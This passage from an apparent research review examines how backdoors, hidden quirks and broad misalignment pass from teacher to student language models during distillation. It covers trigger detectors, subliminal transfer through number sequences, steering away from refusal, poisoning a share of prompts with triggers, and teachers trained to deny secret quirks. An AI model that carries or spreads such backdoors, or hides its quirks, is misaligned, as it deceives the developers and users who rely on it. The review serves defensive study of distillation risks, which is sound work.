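where $f$ is the logit for insecure code minus the logit for secure code. The hidden unit $h_1$ does the ordinary work, and $h_2$ detects the trigger. The trigger is a string made of four fragments, and $h_2$ is 0.5 times the number of those fragments in the prompt. Clean prompts contain one fragment at most, so $h_2$ never exceeds 0.5, the second term is zero, and $f = h_1$. The full trigger raises $h_2$ to 2 and $f$ by 10, which multiplies the odds of insecure code by about 22,000.

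A student trained to match only outputs can fit the clean data perfectly with $f = h_1$. This solution has no backdoor, and training on the clean data does not push the student to develop one.

If the student matches $h_1$ and $h_2$ instead, it has to learn that each fragment adds 0.5 to $h_2$. Its own $h_2$ will then reach 2 on the full trigger, although no training prompt took it above 0.5. To reach 2, the student must have seen every fragment in the clean data. If one never appears there, the student cannot learn its weight, and the full trigger takes $h_2$ only to 1.5. If two are missing, $h_2$ reaches only 1, which is too low to have any effect.

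If the student trains its own later layers on clean outputs, they can still learn $f = h_1$ and ignore the detector. If it reuses the teacher's later layers, its output shifts by 10, as the teacher's does. Some methods do reuse part of the teacher. *Function-Consistent Feature Distillation* (2023) describes one, SimKD, in which the student reuses the teacher's classifier layer. A shared base model might have the same effect. If the base already had a pathway from $h_2$ to insecure code, and the attacker's fine-tuning only added the detector, a student that starts from that base already has the rest of the backdoor.

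| What the student matches on clean data | $h_2$ under the trigger | Shift in $f$ under the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | anything | 0 if it learns $f = h_1$ |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$, with its own later layers | 2 | 0 if they ignore $h_2$ |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$, with the teacher's later layers | 2 | 10 |
| Only the unit $\max(0, h_2 - 1)$ | anything | 0 if the unit stays silent |

In the last row, the developer matches the detector after the nonlinearity. The unit $\max(0, h_2 - 1)$ is zero on every clean prompt, so a student can match it with a constant zero. Its derivatives are also zero, so $F_{\text{hid}}$ misses the teacher's change completely. Matching $h_2$, one operation earlier, would have copied the detector.

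Many language models use functions that don't switch off so completely, such as GELU, a smooth approximation to $\max(0, x)$. With GELU, the second term of $f$ differs by about 0.04 between a clean prompt with one fragment and a clean prompt with none, while $h_2$ differs by 0.5. The outputs then contain a faint trace of the detector, but a student could reproduce such a small difference with a linear term and still have no backdoor.

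An activation target can pass on a backdoor that outputs wouldn't only if the matched layers vary with the teacher's trigger detector on clean data. The student must also generalize from those small variations to the full trigger, and its later layers must act on the result. A preference that shifts the hidden states on every prompt also shifts the output probabilities, unless later layers remove the shift. If the shift reaches the outputs, both kinds of target can transmit the preference, and activations would mostly offer a stronger signal.

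### Teachers and students with different base models

The calculation of the first training step assumes that the student starts from the teacher's original weights. With different base models, the gap between the teacher's activations $a_T$ and the student's $a_S$ has two parts:

$$a_T(\theta_T) - a_S(\theta_S) = \big[a_T(\theta_T) - a_T(\theta_T^0)\big] + \big[a_T(\theta_T^0) - a_S(\theta_S)\big]$$

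Here $\theta_T^0$ are the teacher's weights before it acquired the disposition. The first bracket is the effect of the disposition, and the second is the difference between the two base models. The second is usually much larger, so at first the disposition has little effect on the student's training.

A developer might therefore hope to prevent hidden transfer by choosing a student with a different base model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a reason for this hope, arguing that a student can pick up a trait from unrelated data only if it shares the teacher's internal structures for turning traits into shifts in the output distribution. This requires the two networks to start out very similar, unless such structures emerge naturally from similar training data.

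In practice the protection is partial. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small Pythia models on number sequences from teachers that preferred a certain animal. When teacher and student came from the same base model, 97% of students gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median gain among these was 35.3 percentage points. When the base models differed in both initial weights and data order, 19% of students did so, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

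With the teacher's full probabilities as the target, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for pairs with the same base model. This doesn't establish that richer targets remove the protection from using different base models, because these teachers learned their preference in another way and their probabilities include those of the animal names themselves. Tang and colleagues also tested a variant that kept only the teacher's most likely tokens. When they removed the animal names from the loss, transfer from a 160-million-parameter model to a 410-million-parameter one almost disappeared, though some transfer remained when the base model was the same. Much of what transferred between different base models was therefore fairly visible in the teacher's probabilities for the animal names.

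Madl found that a teacher's preference for a single token passed undiminished to an independently pretrained student, even though the loss left that token out. The token's average probability was 0.58 in this student, compared with 0.53 in a student with the same base as the teacher. Madl's explanation is that separately trained language models develop similar output heads, in which the same tokens are close neighbours, and that the student learns the preference from the omitted token's neighbours.

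A different base model should thus protect best against dispositions that depend on the hidden layers, where the two models have less in common. Activation matching might weaken this protection, because its loss makes the student's hidden layers resemble the teacher's. In Chauhan and Shah's digit networks, transfer rose and fell with the similarity of the hidden layers, which came only from the shared initialization. An activation loss could make the hidden layers similar without a shared initialization. *Understanding the Effects of Projectors in Knowledge Distillation* (2023) offers some support from image models, reporting that students trained on features through a learned projection had representations more similar to the teacher's than those of students trained without the projection.

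There are good reasons why this hypothesis might be wrong. A learned projection can absorb much of the mismatch between the two models, and the developer discards it after training. The student may then hold the teacher's features in coordinates that its own later layers can't use, like the digit students with new digit rows. The loss also aligns the models only on the distillation data, so it does little to transfer a backdoor whose trigger has nothing in common with that data.

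A test would need four students distilled from one backdoored teacher. Two would share the teacher's base model and two would use a different one, with one student in each pair trained on the teacher's outputs and the other on its activations. If the hypothesis is right, changing the base model should reduce the attack success rate less for the students trained on activations than for those trained on outputs.

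## Language models that pick up traits from number sequences

A language model trained only on a teacher's text can acquire a preference that the text never mentions, even though a token carries far less information than a hidden state. In several experiments, the student's activations also shifted in the same direction as the teacher's, so a developer who copies only text may be copying activations indirectly.

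### The original experiments

To make a teacher, Cloud and colleagues gave a copy of a base model a trait, either by fine-tuning it or through a system prompt, an instruction that precedes every conversation. One such prompt told the model that it loved owls. The experiment then had four steps:

1. The teacher continued short lists of numbers.
2. A filter discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the required format.
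3. The student, another copy of the same base model, trained on the remaining answers without the system prompt.
4. The student answered many differently worded questions about its favourite animal.

Students named the teacher's favourite animal more often than the base model did, and more often than control students trained on numbers from a teacher with no trait. The second comparison controls for the possibility that training on numbers by itself changes a model's favourite animal. The effect held for several animals and trees, and when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

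The effect can be very large, but it varies by animal. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the open model Qwen2.5-7B and a teacher model with a preference for cats. After training on 25,800 number sequences, their best student named the cat in 87% of its answers. Cloud and colleagues had found transfer for only four animals with the same model (cat, penguin, panda and phoenix), according to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026).

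Misalignment passed to students too. A model trained to write insecure code often becomes broadly misaligned, giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Cloud and colleagues used a misaligned teacher of this kind and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its answers. In another version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the filter kept only correct solutions that looked aligned. Students of the misaligned teacher gave misaligned answers, while students of aligned teachers did not. The version with reasoning is closest to real distillation, where developers train on a teacher's solutions and filter them for correctness. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) describes the effect as modest, and as diffuse because the students became generally misaligned without acquiring any specific harmful aim.

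Cloud and colleagues could not find the traits by inspecting the data. Language models prompted to classify the sequences did not reliably detect the traits, and neither did a model that was given the sequences as examples in its prompt instead of being trained on them.

Transfer mostly failed when the two base models differed. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed a student based on the same model but not one based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the 2026 *Nature* version of the work, therefore describes the condition for transfer as base models that are the same "or behaviourally matched". Tang and colleagues found some weak transfer in small Pythia models even without such a match.

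It is less certain that students acquire the teacher's attitude towards a topic along with the topic itself. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on 100,000 sequences each from teachers that loved or hated something. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teacher named a cat in 42% of answers, students of the cat-hating teacher in 39%, and the original model in 8%. But attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students of the loving teacher named as their favourite in 65% of answers and students of the hating teacher in 3%. At least for some traits, a student might therefore pick up a dangerous topic from its teacher without the teacher's inclination to act on it.

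### The student learns an internal direction

A steering vector is a direction in activation space that shifts a model's behaviour towards a trait when someone adds it to the model's activations. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank and colleagues argue that the teacher's system prompt acts much like such a vector, and that the student learns a similar one. They measured two average shifts in the hidden states:

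$$v_T = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_0(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h_0(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big], \qquad v_S = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_S(s_{\text{neutral}}, x) - h_0(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a request for numbers, $s$ is the system prompt, and $h_0$ and $h_S$ are the hidden states of the original model and the student. The vector $v_T$ is the change that the trait prompt makes in the teacher, and $v_S$ is the change that training makes in the student. The cosine similarity between $v_T$ and $v_S$ rose steadily over the first 1,000 training steps, but it stayed at about 0.1 for students of a neutral teacher.

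The similarity could be a side effect of whatever really transmits the trait, so Blank and colleagues also intervened on each vector:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Add $v_S$ to the original model, with no training | The model shows the trait significantly more often |
| Reset the student's activations along $v_S$ to the original model's values | The student loses over half of the trait behaviour |
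| Remove $v_T$ from the prompted teacher while it writes numbers | Its students acquire almost none of the trait |
| Add $v_T$ to a teacher that has no trait prompt | Its students acquire the trait |

This is good evidence that the vectors account for much of the preference. Blank and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors don't account for all of it, because some of the preference remains in Qwen after the reset. They got similar results with code, with paraphrased text, and with a teacher that had acquired its preference through fine-tuning.

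The account also helps predict which traits transfer. Across 16 animals, those that a steering vector could make Qwen prefer were generally the ones its students came to prefer, with a correlation of 0.75. Neither steering nor training on the teacher's numbers had an effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs.

Blank and colleagues also steered teachers with random vectors, which have no recognizable meaning. The students' activations still moved in the corresponding direction, but the students did not pick up a trait. Output distillation can therefore transfer an internal feature without any visible behaviour, which one might have expected only from activation targets.

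### How precise is the copy?

Morgulis and Hewitt created the teacher's trait with a steering vector. They optimized the vector to make a chosen answer more likely, then added it to a band of the teacher's layers while the teacher wrote numbers. Students trained on 10,000 of these sequences shifted along the same vector. When they moved the band to later layers, the student's shift also peaked in later layers. Subtracting the vector from the teacher generally shifted the student the opposite way.

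They then tested how much of the teacher's vector could be recovered from the numbers. They froze the original model and trained a single new vector to help it predict the teacher's numbers. This vector had a high cosine similarity with the teacher's, even for traits such as the belief that AI is superior to humans. When they added the recovered vector to Qwen at high strength, the model wrote that AI is superior to humans. The ordinary students still gave such sentences a low probability, perhaps because their existing preferences and safety training suppressed them. If so, testing only a student's answers would underestimate what it had copied.

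The recovery did not work for teachers with a system prompt. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, by Hadley and Gultepe, reports a similar contrast in Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. When the teacher had a steering vector at one layer, the student's activations matched that vector most closely at the same layer. Students of prompted teachers showed no such peak, even though they acquired the preference at least as strongly. A single vector trained on a prompted teacher's numbers failed to reproduce the preference, but one trained on a steered teacher's numbers reproduced it better than ordinary fine-tuning did.

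Hadley and Gultepe conclude that students imitate their teachers' individual activations. A steered teacher is easy to imitate because all the changes come from one vector. A system prompt alters all the attention patterns and the activations in every layer, and a single vector may not be able to reproduce those changes.

This seems to contradict Blank and colleagues, whose main experiments used prompted teachers. Part of the disagreement may come from how each team built its comparison vector. Blank and colleagues measured the effect of the prompt that expressed the preference. Hadley and Gultepe took the model's activations when asked to talk about cats and subtracted its average activations for 55 animals. A student that has copied the effect of "you love cats" need not closely resemble Hadley and Gultepe's vector.

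However, this doesn't explain why training a single vector on the prompted teacher's numbers failed. That failure could be due to the choice of model or the use of one fixed layer. Amjith and colleagues provide some support for Blank and colleagues from a third model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which is also the text encoder of an image generator. Students of a teacher prompted to love cats raised the generator's share of cat pictures by 5.3 percentage points. Adding only the average change in their activations to the original model raised it by 7.2 points. Vector copying is well established for steered teachers, but for prompted teachers it probably explains much of the effect in some models and less in others.

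### Copying activations through outputs

The earlier approximation of the KL divergence, for an error in the last hidden state, extends to a steering vector at any layer. Suppose that the teacher is the original model with a small vector $v$ added at one layer, and that the student can learn only a vector $u$ at the same layer. The matrix $G$ of derivatives of the logits with respect to that layer's activations then takes the place of the output head:

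$$\tfrac{1}{2}(u-v)^\top M (u-v), \qquad M = \mathbb{E}\big[G^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top)G\big]$$

As before, this loss is minimized at $u = v$, like the activation loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u - v\rVert^2$, but it weights the directions unequally. The same is true on average for training on sampled text.

The weighting determines how fast the student learns each part of the vector. Suppose $v$ has two components, which $M$ weights by 1 and 0.01, and the learning rate is 0.01. After 300 steps of gradient descent, a student that matches outputs has copied 95% of the first component but only 3% of the second. A student that matches activations has copied 95% of both.

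If teacher and student share a base model and a trait shifts the activations on every prompt, output distillation can therefore copy that shift, though more slowly and less completely than activation distillation. A real student can change all its weights, so it could match the numbers in other ways, but the experiments with steered teachers indicate that it often learns the vector.

The shared base model matters because $G$ depends on its weights. Hadley and Gultepe found evidence that a trait's effects on the numbers are accidents of those particular weights. When they added random noise to the weights that teacher and student shared, the student's preference shifted 1.9 times as much in Gemma and 1.3 times as much in Llama. If the numbers reflected real associations with the animal, the noise should have weakened the transfer.

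None of this applies to a backdoor that stays inactive on the training prompts. In that case, activation targets may still have the advantage shown in the trigger-detector example.

### Which tokens carry the signal

An output loss gives little weight to positions where the teacher is nearly certain of the next token, so most of the signal should come from positions where several continuations are plausible. This fits earlier findings by Schrodi and colleagues, who traced the effect to divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different continuations. Amjith and colleagues recount that leaving these tokens out of the loss mostly removed the transfer.

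Divergence tokens and steering vectors are compatible explanations. The tokens are where the teacher's internal shift shows up in the text, and the student learns the vector from them. Other researchers attribute the link between numbers and animals to entangled output tokens, whose probabilities rise and fall together.

A teacher isn't necessary, however. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, trained models on numbers that a computer had drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 999. They estimated whether training on each number in the replies would push the model towards or away from a chosen animal. When they left selected numbers out of the loss, the models' favourite animals changed. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between random seeds for the same training recipe.

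This experiment had no teacher activations to copy, so imitating a teacher can't be the only way for numbers to create a preference. It seems to be enough for the updates from many tokens to add up in one direction. A biased teacher produces such a set of tokens without anyone selecting them.

### The dispute over adapters and optimizers

Most of these students trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix $W_0$, the adapted matrix is

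$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. The number $r$, the rank, limits how many independent directions the correction can use, and $\alpha$ sets its scale. In full fine-tuning, by contrast, every weight can change freely.

Nief and colleagues varied the LoRA rank and found that transfer rose and then fell as rank increased. The preference for cats was strongest at rank 8, and those for eagles, owls and wolves were strongest at rank 64. Full fine-tuning transferred nothing, so they called subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer with full fine-tuning in three models.

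Their second condition is that the student needs an adaptive optimizer such as Adam. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), their students fitted the numbers about as well but didn't acquire the preference. The gradients still contained a small, consistent component along the teacher's vector, but the very large gradients of a few adapter weights outweighed it. Adam shrinks the updates to those weights.

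Feng and colleagues showed that neither condition is necessary. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for all ranks, although lower ranks need higher rates under their choice of $\alpha$. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, transfer no longer rose and then fell as rank increased. It was strongest at rank 1 and declined steadily up to rank 256.

Transfer also depended on the amount of data. With 25,800 sequences, the fully fine-tuned student named the cat in only 3% of answers, but with 500,000 sequences, both full fine-tuning and every rank transferred the preference strongly. At the higher ranks, repetition did not make up for having fewer distinct sequences, since students that went through the same 10,000 sequences 40 times had a weaker preference than students that saw 25,800 different ones twice.

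| Study | Source of the teacher's trait | Full fine-tuning | Plain SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues | System prompt | No transfer with 10,000 sequences | No transfer |
| Nief and colleagues | System prompt | No transfer with 10,000 sequences | Transfer |
| Morgulis and Hewitt | Steering vector | Transfer with 10,000 sequences | Transfer |
| Feng and colleagues | System prompt | Transfer with 500,000 sequences | Transfer with 100,000 sequences |

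Feng and colleagues interpret low rank as a form of regularization, a constraint that favours simpler solutions. A student with few examples and many free weights can memorize the sequences. When the student is constrained or has more examples, learning one simple change that explains all the numbers becomes easier than memorizing them, and a preference for cats appears to be such a change. Consistent with this, penalizing the size of the adapter's weights made rank-256 students acquire the preference at least about as strongly as rank-8 students trained without a penalty.

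The reported rates of subliminal learning are somewhat inflated, since Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer among students that still wrote coherent text. This is the right choice for judging whether transfer can happen. Developers often distil models on far more than 10,000 examples, so the earlier failures of full fine-tuning offer little reassurance. More complex traits could behave differently. In the digit experiment, transfer peaked at ranks of 8 to 64, perhaps because reading digits takes more than one simple change.

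### Dependence on the prompt

Another finding by Nief and colleagues has held up better. Their students usually showed the preference only when tested with the system prompt used in training. A student of a wolf-loving teacher, trained under Qwen's default prompt, named the wolf in up to 50.4% of answers under that prompt. With an empty prompt, it did so in at most 13.1%, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%. Another student, trained under a prompt that called the model ChatGPT, reached 97.9% under that prompt and no more than 1% under Qwen's default prompt.

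Nief and colleagues switched the adapter on and off at individual tokens and traced much of the effect to the word "Qwen" in the system prompt. Switching the adapter on only at that word reproduced most of the preference, even when it was on only in the early layers. Switching it on everywhere else produced little of the preference. Feng and colleagues' student models had the same default prompt in training and testing, so their reply does not count against this result.

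The student's shift thus isn't always constant across contexts. In these cases, the familiar prompt acts somewhat like a backdoor trigger, and someone who tests the student under a different prompt may miss the trait. Results also vary with details such as the choice of model. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, whereas Hadley and Gultepe got preference rates of almost 100% from Llama 3.1 8B with prompted teachers.

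### Weakened refusals from harmless answers

A preference for a particular animal is easy to measure but harmless. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) studied a more serious trait, the willingness to answer dangerous requests, in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. They computed a refusal direction by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless prompts from its average activations on harmful ones. Subtracting this direction from the teacher's activations makes the teacher refuse less often.

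The steered teacher then answered 1,000 harmless prompts, and a student with the same base model trained on the answers. A control student trained on an unsteered teacher's answers to the same prompts. Konig and colleagues gave every model 100 harmful requests, had GPT-4.1 judge the answers, and calculated a transfer ratio:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{student's unsafe rate} - \text{control student's unsafe rate}}{\text{steered teacher's unsafe rate} - \text{unsteered teacher's unsafe rate}}$$

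A ratio of 0 means the student lost no more safety than the control student did, and a ratio of 1 means it lost as much as the teacher did. The table gives the shares of unsafe answers.

| Steering strength | Qwen2.5-7B teacher | Qwen2.5-7B student | $\tau$ | Llama-2-7B teacher | Llama-2-7B student | $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 4% | 6% | – | 1% | 2% | – |
| −0.10 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 | 14% | 1% | −0.08 |
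| −0.15 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
| −0.20 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
| −0.25 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |

The Qwen students became less safe with each increase in steering, but the Llama students remained almost as safe as their control until the teacher was unsafe on nearly every request. Konig and colleagues attribute the difference to stronger alignment in Llama's base model, but they didn't test this. With 100 requests per model, the smaller differences are unreliable, though the large ones are well outside the margin of error. The last Llama result is less trustworthy than the others because 19% of that teacher's outputs were degenerate.

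The Qwen result is worrying for developers because a student trained on answers to harmless questions gave unsafe answers to 60% of harmful ones. It is weaker evidence that a trait can pass through data unrelated to it in meaning. Konig and colleagues removed repetitive and failed answers but didn't filter out signs of a more compliant manner, such as fewer warnings, which the student could have learned through ordinary imitation. They also didn't steer a teacher along a random direction, so some of the lost safety could come from training on the answers of any steered model, whatever the direction.

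## Backdoors and quirks copied from text and from probabilities

If a teacher's probabilities pass on more hidden dispositions than its text, a developer might expect activations to pass on even more, because they are more detailed than probabilities. Several recent experiments compare text with probabilities, and one of them holds the training data fixed.

### The same data with two losses

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) gave each teacher one of two hidden properties. Some teachers had a backdoor that made them refuse any request containing a trigger, and others had trained on questions from a science benchmark. The teachers were Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B models, and each was distilled into a student with the same base model and a smaller student.

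The students trained on either 3,000 number sequences or the teacher's answers to 3,000 ordinary questions, and the loss used either the text or the teacher's 1,000 highest logits at each position, which made four training setups. No student saw an example of the backdoor. GPT-4o-mini judged the students' responses to triggered requests, and the table gives the percentage that were refusals, averaged over the four students.

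| Trigger | Before distillation | Text, numbers | Logits, numbers | Text, questions | Logits, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination of common words | 0.8 | 1.1 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 57.5 |
| Rare made-up word | 1.8 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 1.3 | 21.5 |
| First five-digit number | 3.5 | 3.5 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 22.0 |
| Second five-digit number | 2.8 | 2.1 | 11.8 | 1.5 | 23.1 |

Students trained on text refused about as rarely as they had before distillation. Students trained on logits refused more often with every trigger, and one Gemma student reached 85.5% with the combination of common words. Most of these results come from single runs, but the gap between 1% and 57.5% is too large and consistent across the four students to be chance. With the common-word combination, the two students that shared the teacher's base model averaged 77% and the two smaller ones 38%. The shared base may have helped,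 or the larger students may have learned more.

Logits had no such advantage for benchmark knowledge. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, students trained on answers to ordinary questions gained an average of 4.8 percentage points with either loss. Students trained on number sequences gained an average of 3.2 points with text and 1.9 with logits. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school-level questions, average gains ranged from 1.9 to 3.2 points, and text did slightly better than logits on both kinds of data.

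The GPQA gains are weak evidence, since the test has only 198 questions and the students started close to the 25% that guessing would give. A student of a clean teacher also gained 2 points from number sequences. The ARC results for the smallest Qwen student are more convincing. Its score rose by 5.5 to 7.3 points across the four routes, while with a clean teacher the change ranged from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 2.0. But the benchmark teachers had practised answering with a single letter in the test's format, and the student may have picked up some of that skill rather than any science.

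### Why the trigger's words matter

Mansurov and colleagues attribute the contrast to how much of the teacher's output each property affects. Benchmark training changes the teacher's probabilities at many positions, even in unrelated text, so even sampled tokens reveal it. A backdoor changes the output only when its trigger is present, so text sampled without the trigger will rarely show any sign of it.

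*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) first tested whether existing kinds of backdoor pass from teacher to student through logits. The teachers were six Llama 2 models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests, and they were distilled on Alpaca, a public set of instructions. The teachers complied with 10% to 93% of triggered requests, but no student complied with more than 5.7%. Five of the six teachers had fairly weak backdoors, so their students' low rates are weaker evidence that backdoors don't transfer, but the student of the teacher with the strongest backdoor complied with only 2%.

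The words in these triggers appeared in only about 1% of the Alpaca instructions. Attackers usually choose rare triggers so that nobody sets them off by accident, but rare triggers also leave the student with almost nothing to learn the backdoor from. When De Muri and colleagues used a combination of words that were common separately but rare together, students complied with up to about 60% of triggered requests. The researchers then removed every instruction that contained any of the words and gradually put them back. The student acquired more of the backdoor as it saw more of these instructions, and most of the effect came from instructions with exactly one of the words.

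A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that a teacher's log-odds of refusing are −12 on a normal prompt and rise by 5 for each of three trigger words:

| Trigger words in the prompt | Log-odds of refusal | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −12 | 0.0006% |
| 1 | −7 | 0.09% |
| 2 | −2 | 12% |
| 3 | 3 | 95% |

If 1,000 training prompts each contain one of the trigger words and none contains two, the teacher's text will include about one refusal on average, with a 40% chance of none. The teacher's probabilities show the raised odds of refusal on all 1,000 prompts. A logit loss gives such an unlikely response little weight, but it pushes the student in the same direction on every prompt. A student that learns the increase for each word and adds these increases together will refuse 95% of requests that contain the full trigger.

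Text could in principle teach the same thing, but only with many more samples. The advantage of logits in this experiment may therefore shrink when a developer has millions of examples instead of 3,000.

The common-word trigger did best on ordinary questions and worst on number sequences, where its words rarely occur. The two numerical triggers did better on number sequences, perhaps because the data contained some of the same digits. Both results fit De Muri and colleagues' explanation.

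They also complicate the earlier example of a trigger detector, in which single fragments of the trigger affected only the teacher's hidden state. Real fine-tuned teachers seem to respond slightly to parts of their triggers, and the response reaches the logits. If so, activations add less for this type of backdoor than the example implied.

Using a different base model for the student than for the teacher did not reliably prevent backdoors from transferring. De Muri and colleagues trained a Llama 2 teacher to reply in French when a prompt contained a trigger. A Mistral student, which comes from another developer, replied in French to 69% of triggered prompts and 3% of others. The backdoor for harmful requests did not transfer, but the Mistral student became less safe in general, complying about 21% of the time with or without the trigger.

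### A backdoor or a dislike of odd prompts?

Mansurov and colleagues' result for rare triggers is puzzling. Their students, distilled from logits on ordinary questions, refused rare triggers 21% to 23% of the time, but De Muri and colleagues found almost no transfer with such triggers. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, found none. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma students on both text and logits from teachers that refused when a rare two-letter string appeared. When no training prompt contained the string, the students were no more likely to refuse it than other odd strings.

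That comparison with other strings may resolve the puzzle. Some of Sumit and colleagues' Qwen teachers refused 99% of prompts that ended in any unfamiliar pair of letters, so a high refusal rate for the trigger alone is weak evidence of what a model has learned. Mansurov and colleagues compared triggered prompts with clean ones but not with prompts containing other odd text. Their students never produced the teacher's exact refusal sentence, and some complained about the trigger itself, for example by calling it invalid in a database query. The students may have learned to object to strange insertions in general.

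This explanation could also account for part of the result for common words, since inserting them at random makes a request ungrammatical and some students replied that they didn't understand it. Testing students of a clean teacher on the same prompts would show how large that part is, but Mansurov and colleagues ran that control only for benchmark knowledge.

Another of their measurements suggests that training on text may be less harmless than the refusal rates imply. They calculated the probability that students gave to each token of the teacher's refusal sentence after a triggered prompt. Averaged over the four triggers, the typical probability for Qwen3-1.7B was 0.7% before distillation, 11% after training on the text of the teacher's answers, and 35% after training on the logits. The student trained on text never produced the sentence, despite this increase. Again, training on any teacher's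 answers might have raised the probability somewhat.

### When the data contain the trigger

Text distillation can easily pass on a backdoor once a few training prompts contain the full trigger, because the teacher then writes the bad behaviour into the data. In *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) put a trigger for harmful answers in 2% of the prompts. Llama students then gave harmful answers to 56.7% of triggered requests after text distillation and 61.7% after logit distillation, a difference well within the variation between runs.

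Sumit and colleagues found a larger gap when 5% of the prompts ended with the trigger. Their small Qwen students refused 62% of triggered requests after training on text and 95% after training on text and logits together. Qwen students trained without a teacher, on the same prompts with human-written answers and the fixed refusal on triggered prompts, refused only about 10%. But Llama and Gemma students trained the same way refused 87% to 93%. In those models, the 150 poisoned examples were enough to create the backdoor, so a backdoor in a student does not prove that its teacher had one.

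An attacker who can add prompts to the training data therefore has little need for a richer target. Logits matter most when the training data lacks the full trigger but often contains its parts.

### Quirks and broad misalignment

Hidden dispositions without a trigger can pass through text, as they did when students trained on numbers written by their teachers, but training on probabilities often makes the transfer stronger. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) used 14 versions of Llama-3.3-70B as teachers. Each had a secret quirk, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had been further trained to deny it. Students with the same base model were trained on the teachers' answers to everyday prompts.

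Students trained on the teachers' 20 most likely tokens at each position admitted to the quirks more often than students trained on text, and did so after fewer training steps. The advantage was greatest for quirks that rarely showed in the teachers' answers. A judge found the rarest quirk in only about 0.01% of those answers. We would expect this advantage if logits reveal tendencies that sampling usually misses.

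In the main experiment, which used logits, the students' peak confession rates during training averaged 65% under the most direct questioning, while their teachers' rates averaged 22%. A student of a teacher with no quirk almost never described 12 of the 14 quirks, so most of these confessions weren't guesses. The experiment was meant to test questioning a suspect model through its student, so it measured what the students said about themselves, and a student could describe a quirk without acting on it. Students based on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B and trained on the same data had an average peak rate of only 18%. A shared base model evidently still helps transfer complicated traits when students train on logits, though the smaller student's size could also have contributed to the difference.

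Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, measured behavior directly. They made Llama-3.1-8B teachers misaligned by training them on bad advice or bad critiques about medicine or sport. Students that started from the same original model then learned from these teachers on harmless prompts, and a filter removed any misaligned teacher answers. The third method in the table is on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and the teacher only scores each token.

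| Training method | Misaligned answers after varied prompts | Misaligned answers after mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Teacher's full probabilities on its own text | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| Teacher's scores for the student's text | 67.2% | 24.5% |

The teachers gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original model. Training on full probabilities transferred more misalignment than training on text for both kinds of data, but the choice of data mattered more than the choice of loss. Open-ended prompts transferred more misalignment than mathematics, even though the mathematics set had over six times as many examples. Open-ended prompts give a misaligned teacher more ways to answer differently from an aligned one.

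Askin and colleagues also had teachers supply probabilities for human-written mathematics solutions. The teachers' students still gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time. Because humans had written the solutions, inspecting the text would not have revealed where the misalignment came from.

### Teachers that only score

In on-policy distillation, the student never trains on text the teacher wrote. The method still passed on more misalignment than the teacher's text did with Askin and colleagues' varied prompts, and about as much with their mathematics problems. The difference was larger for backdoors. Fu and colleagues' students reached an attack success rate of 89.2% when 2% of prompts contained the trigger. They also gave harmful answers to 15.8% of requests without the trigger, so part of the increase was a general loss of safety.

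Fu and colleagues removed all harmful answers before the teacher scored them, and the backdoor still transferred. The transfer therefore doesn't require the teacher to reinforce harmful answers that the student occasionally writes by chance. Askin and colleagues got the same result after removing misaligned answers. The backdoor mostly disappeared when Fu and colleagues averaged the teacher's log-probabilities for triggered and clean versions of each prompt, so the signal was in how the trigger changed the teacher's probabilities for harmless text.

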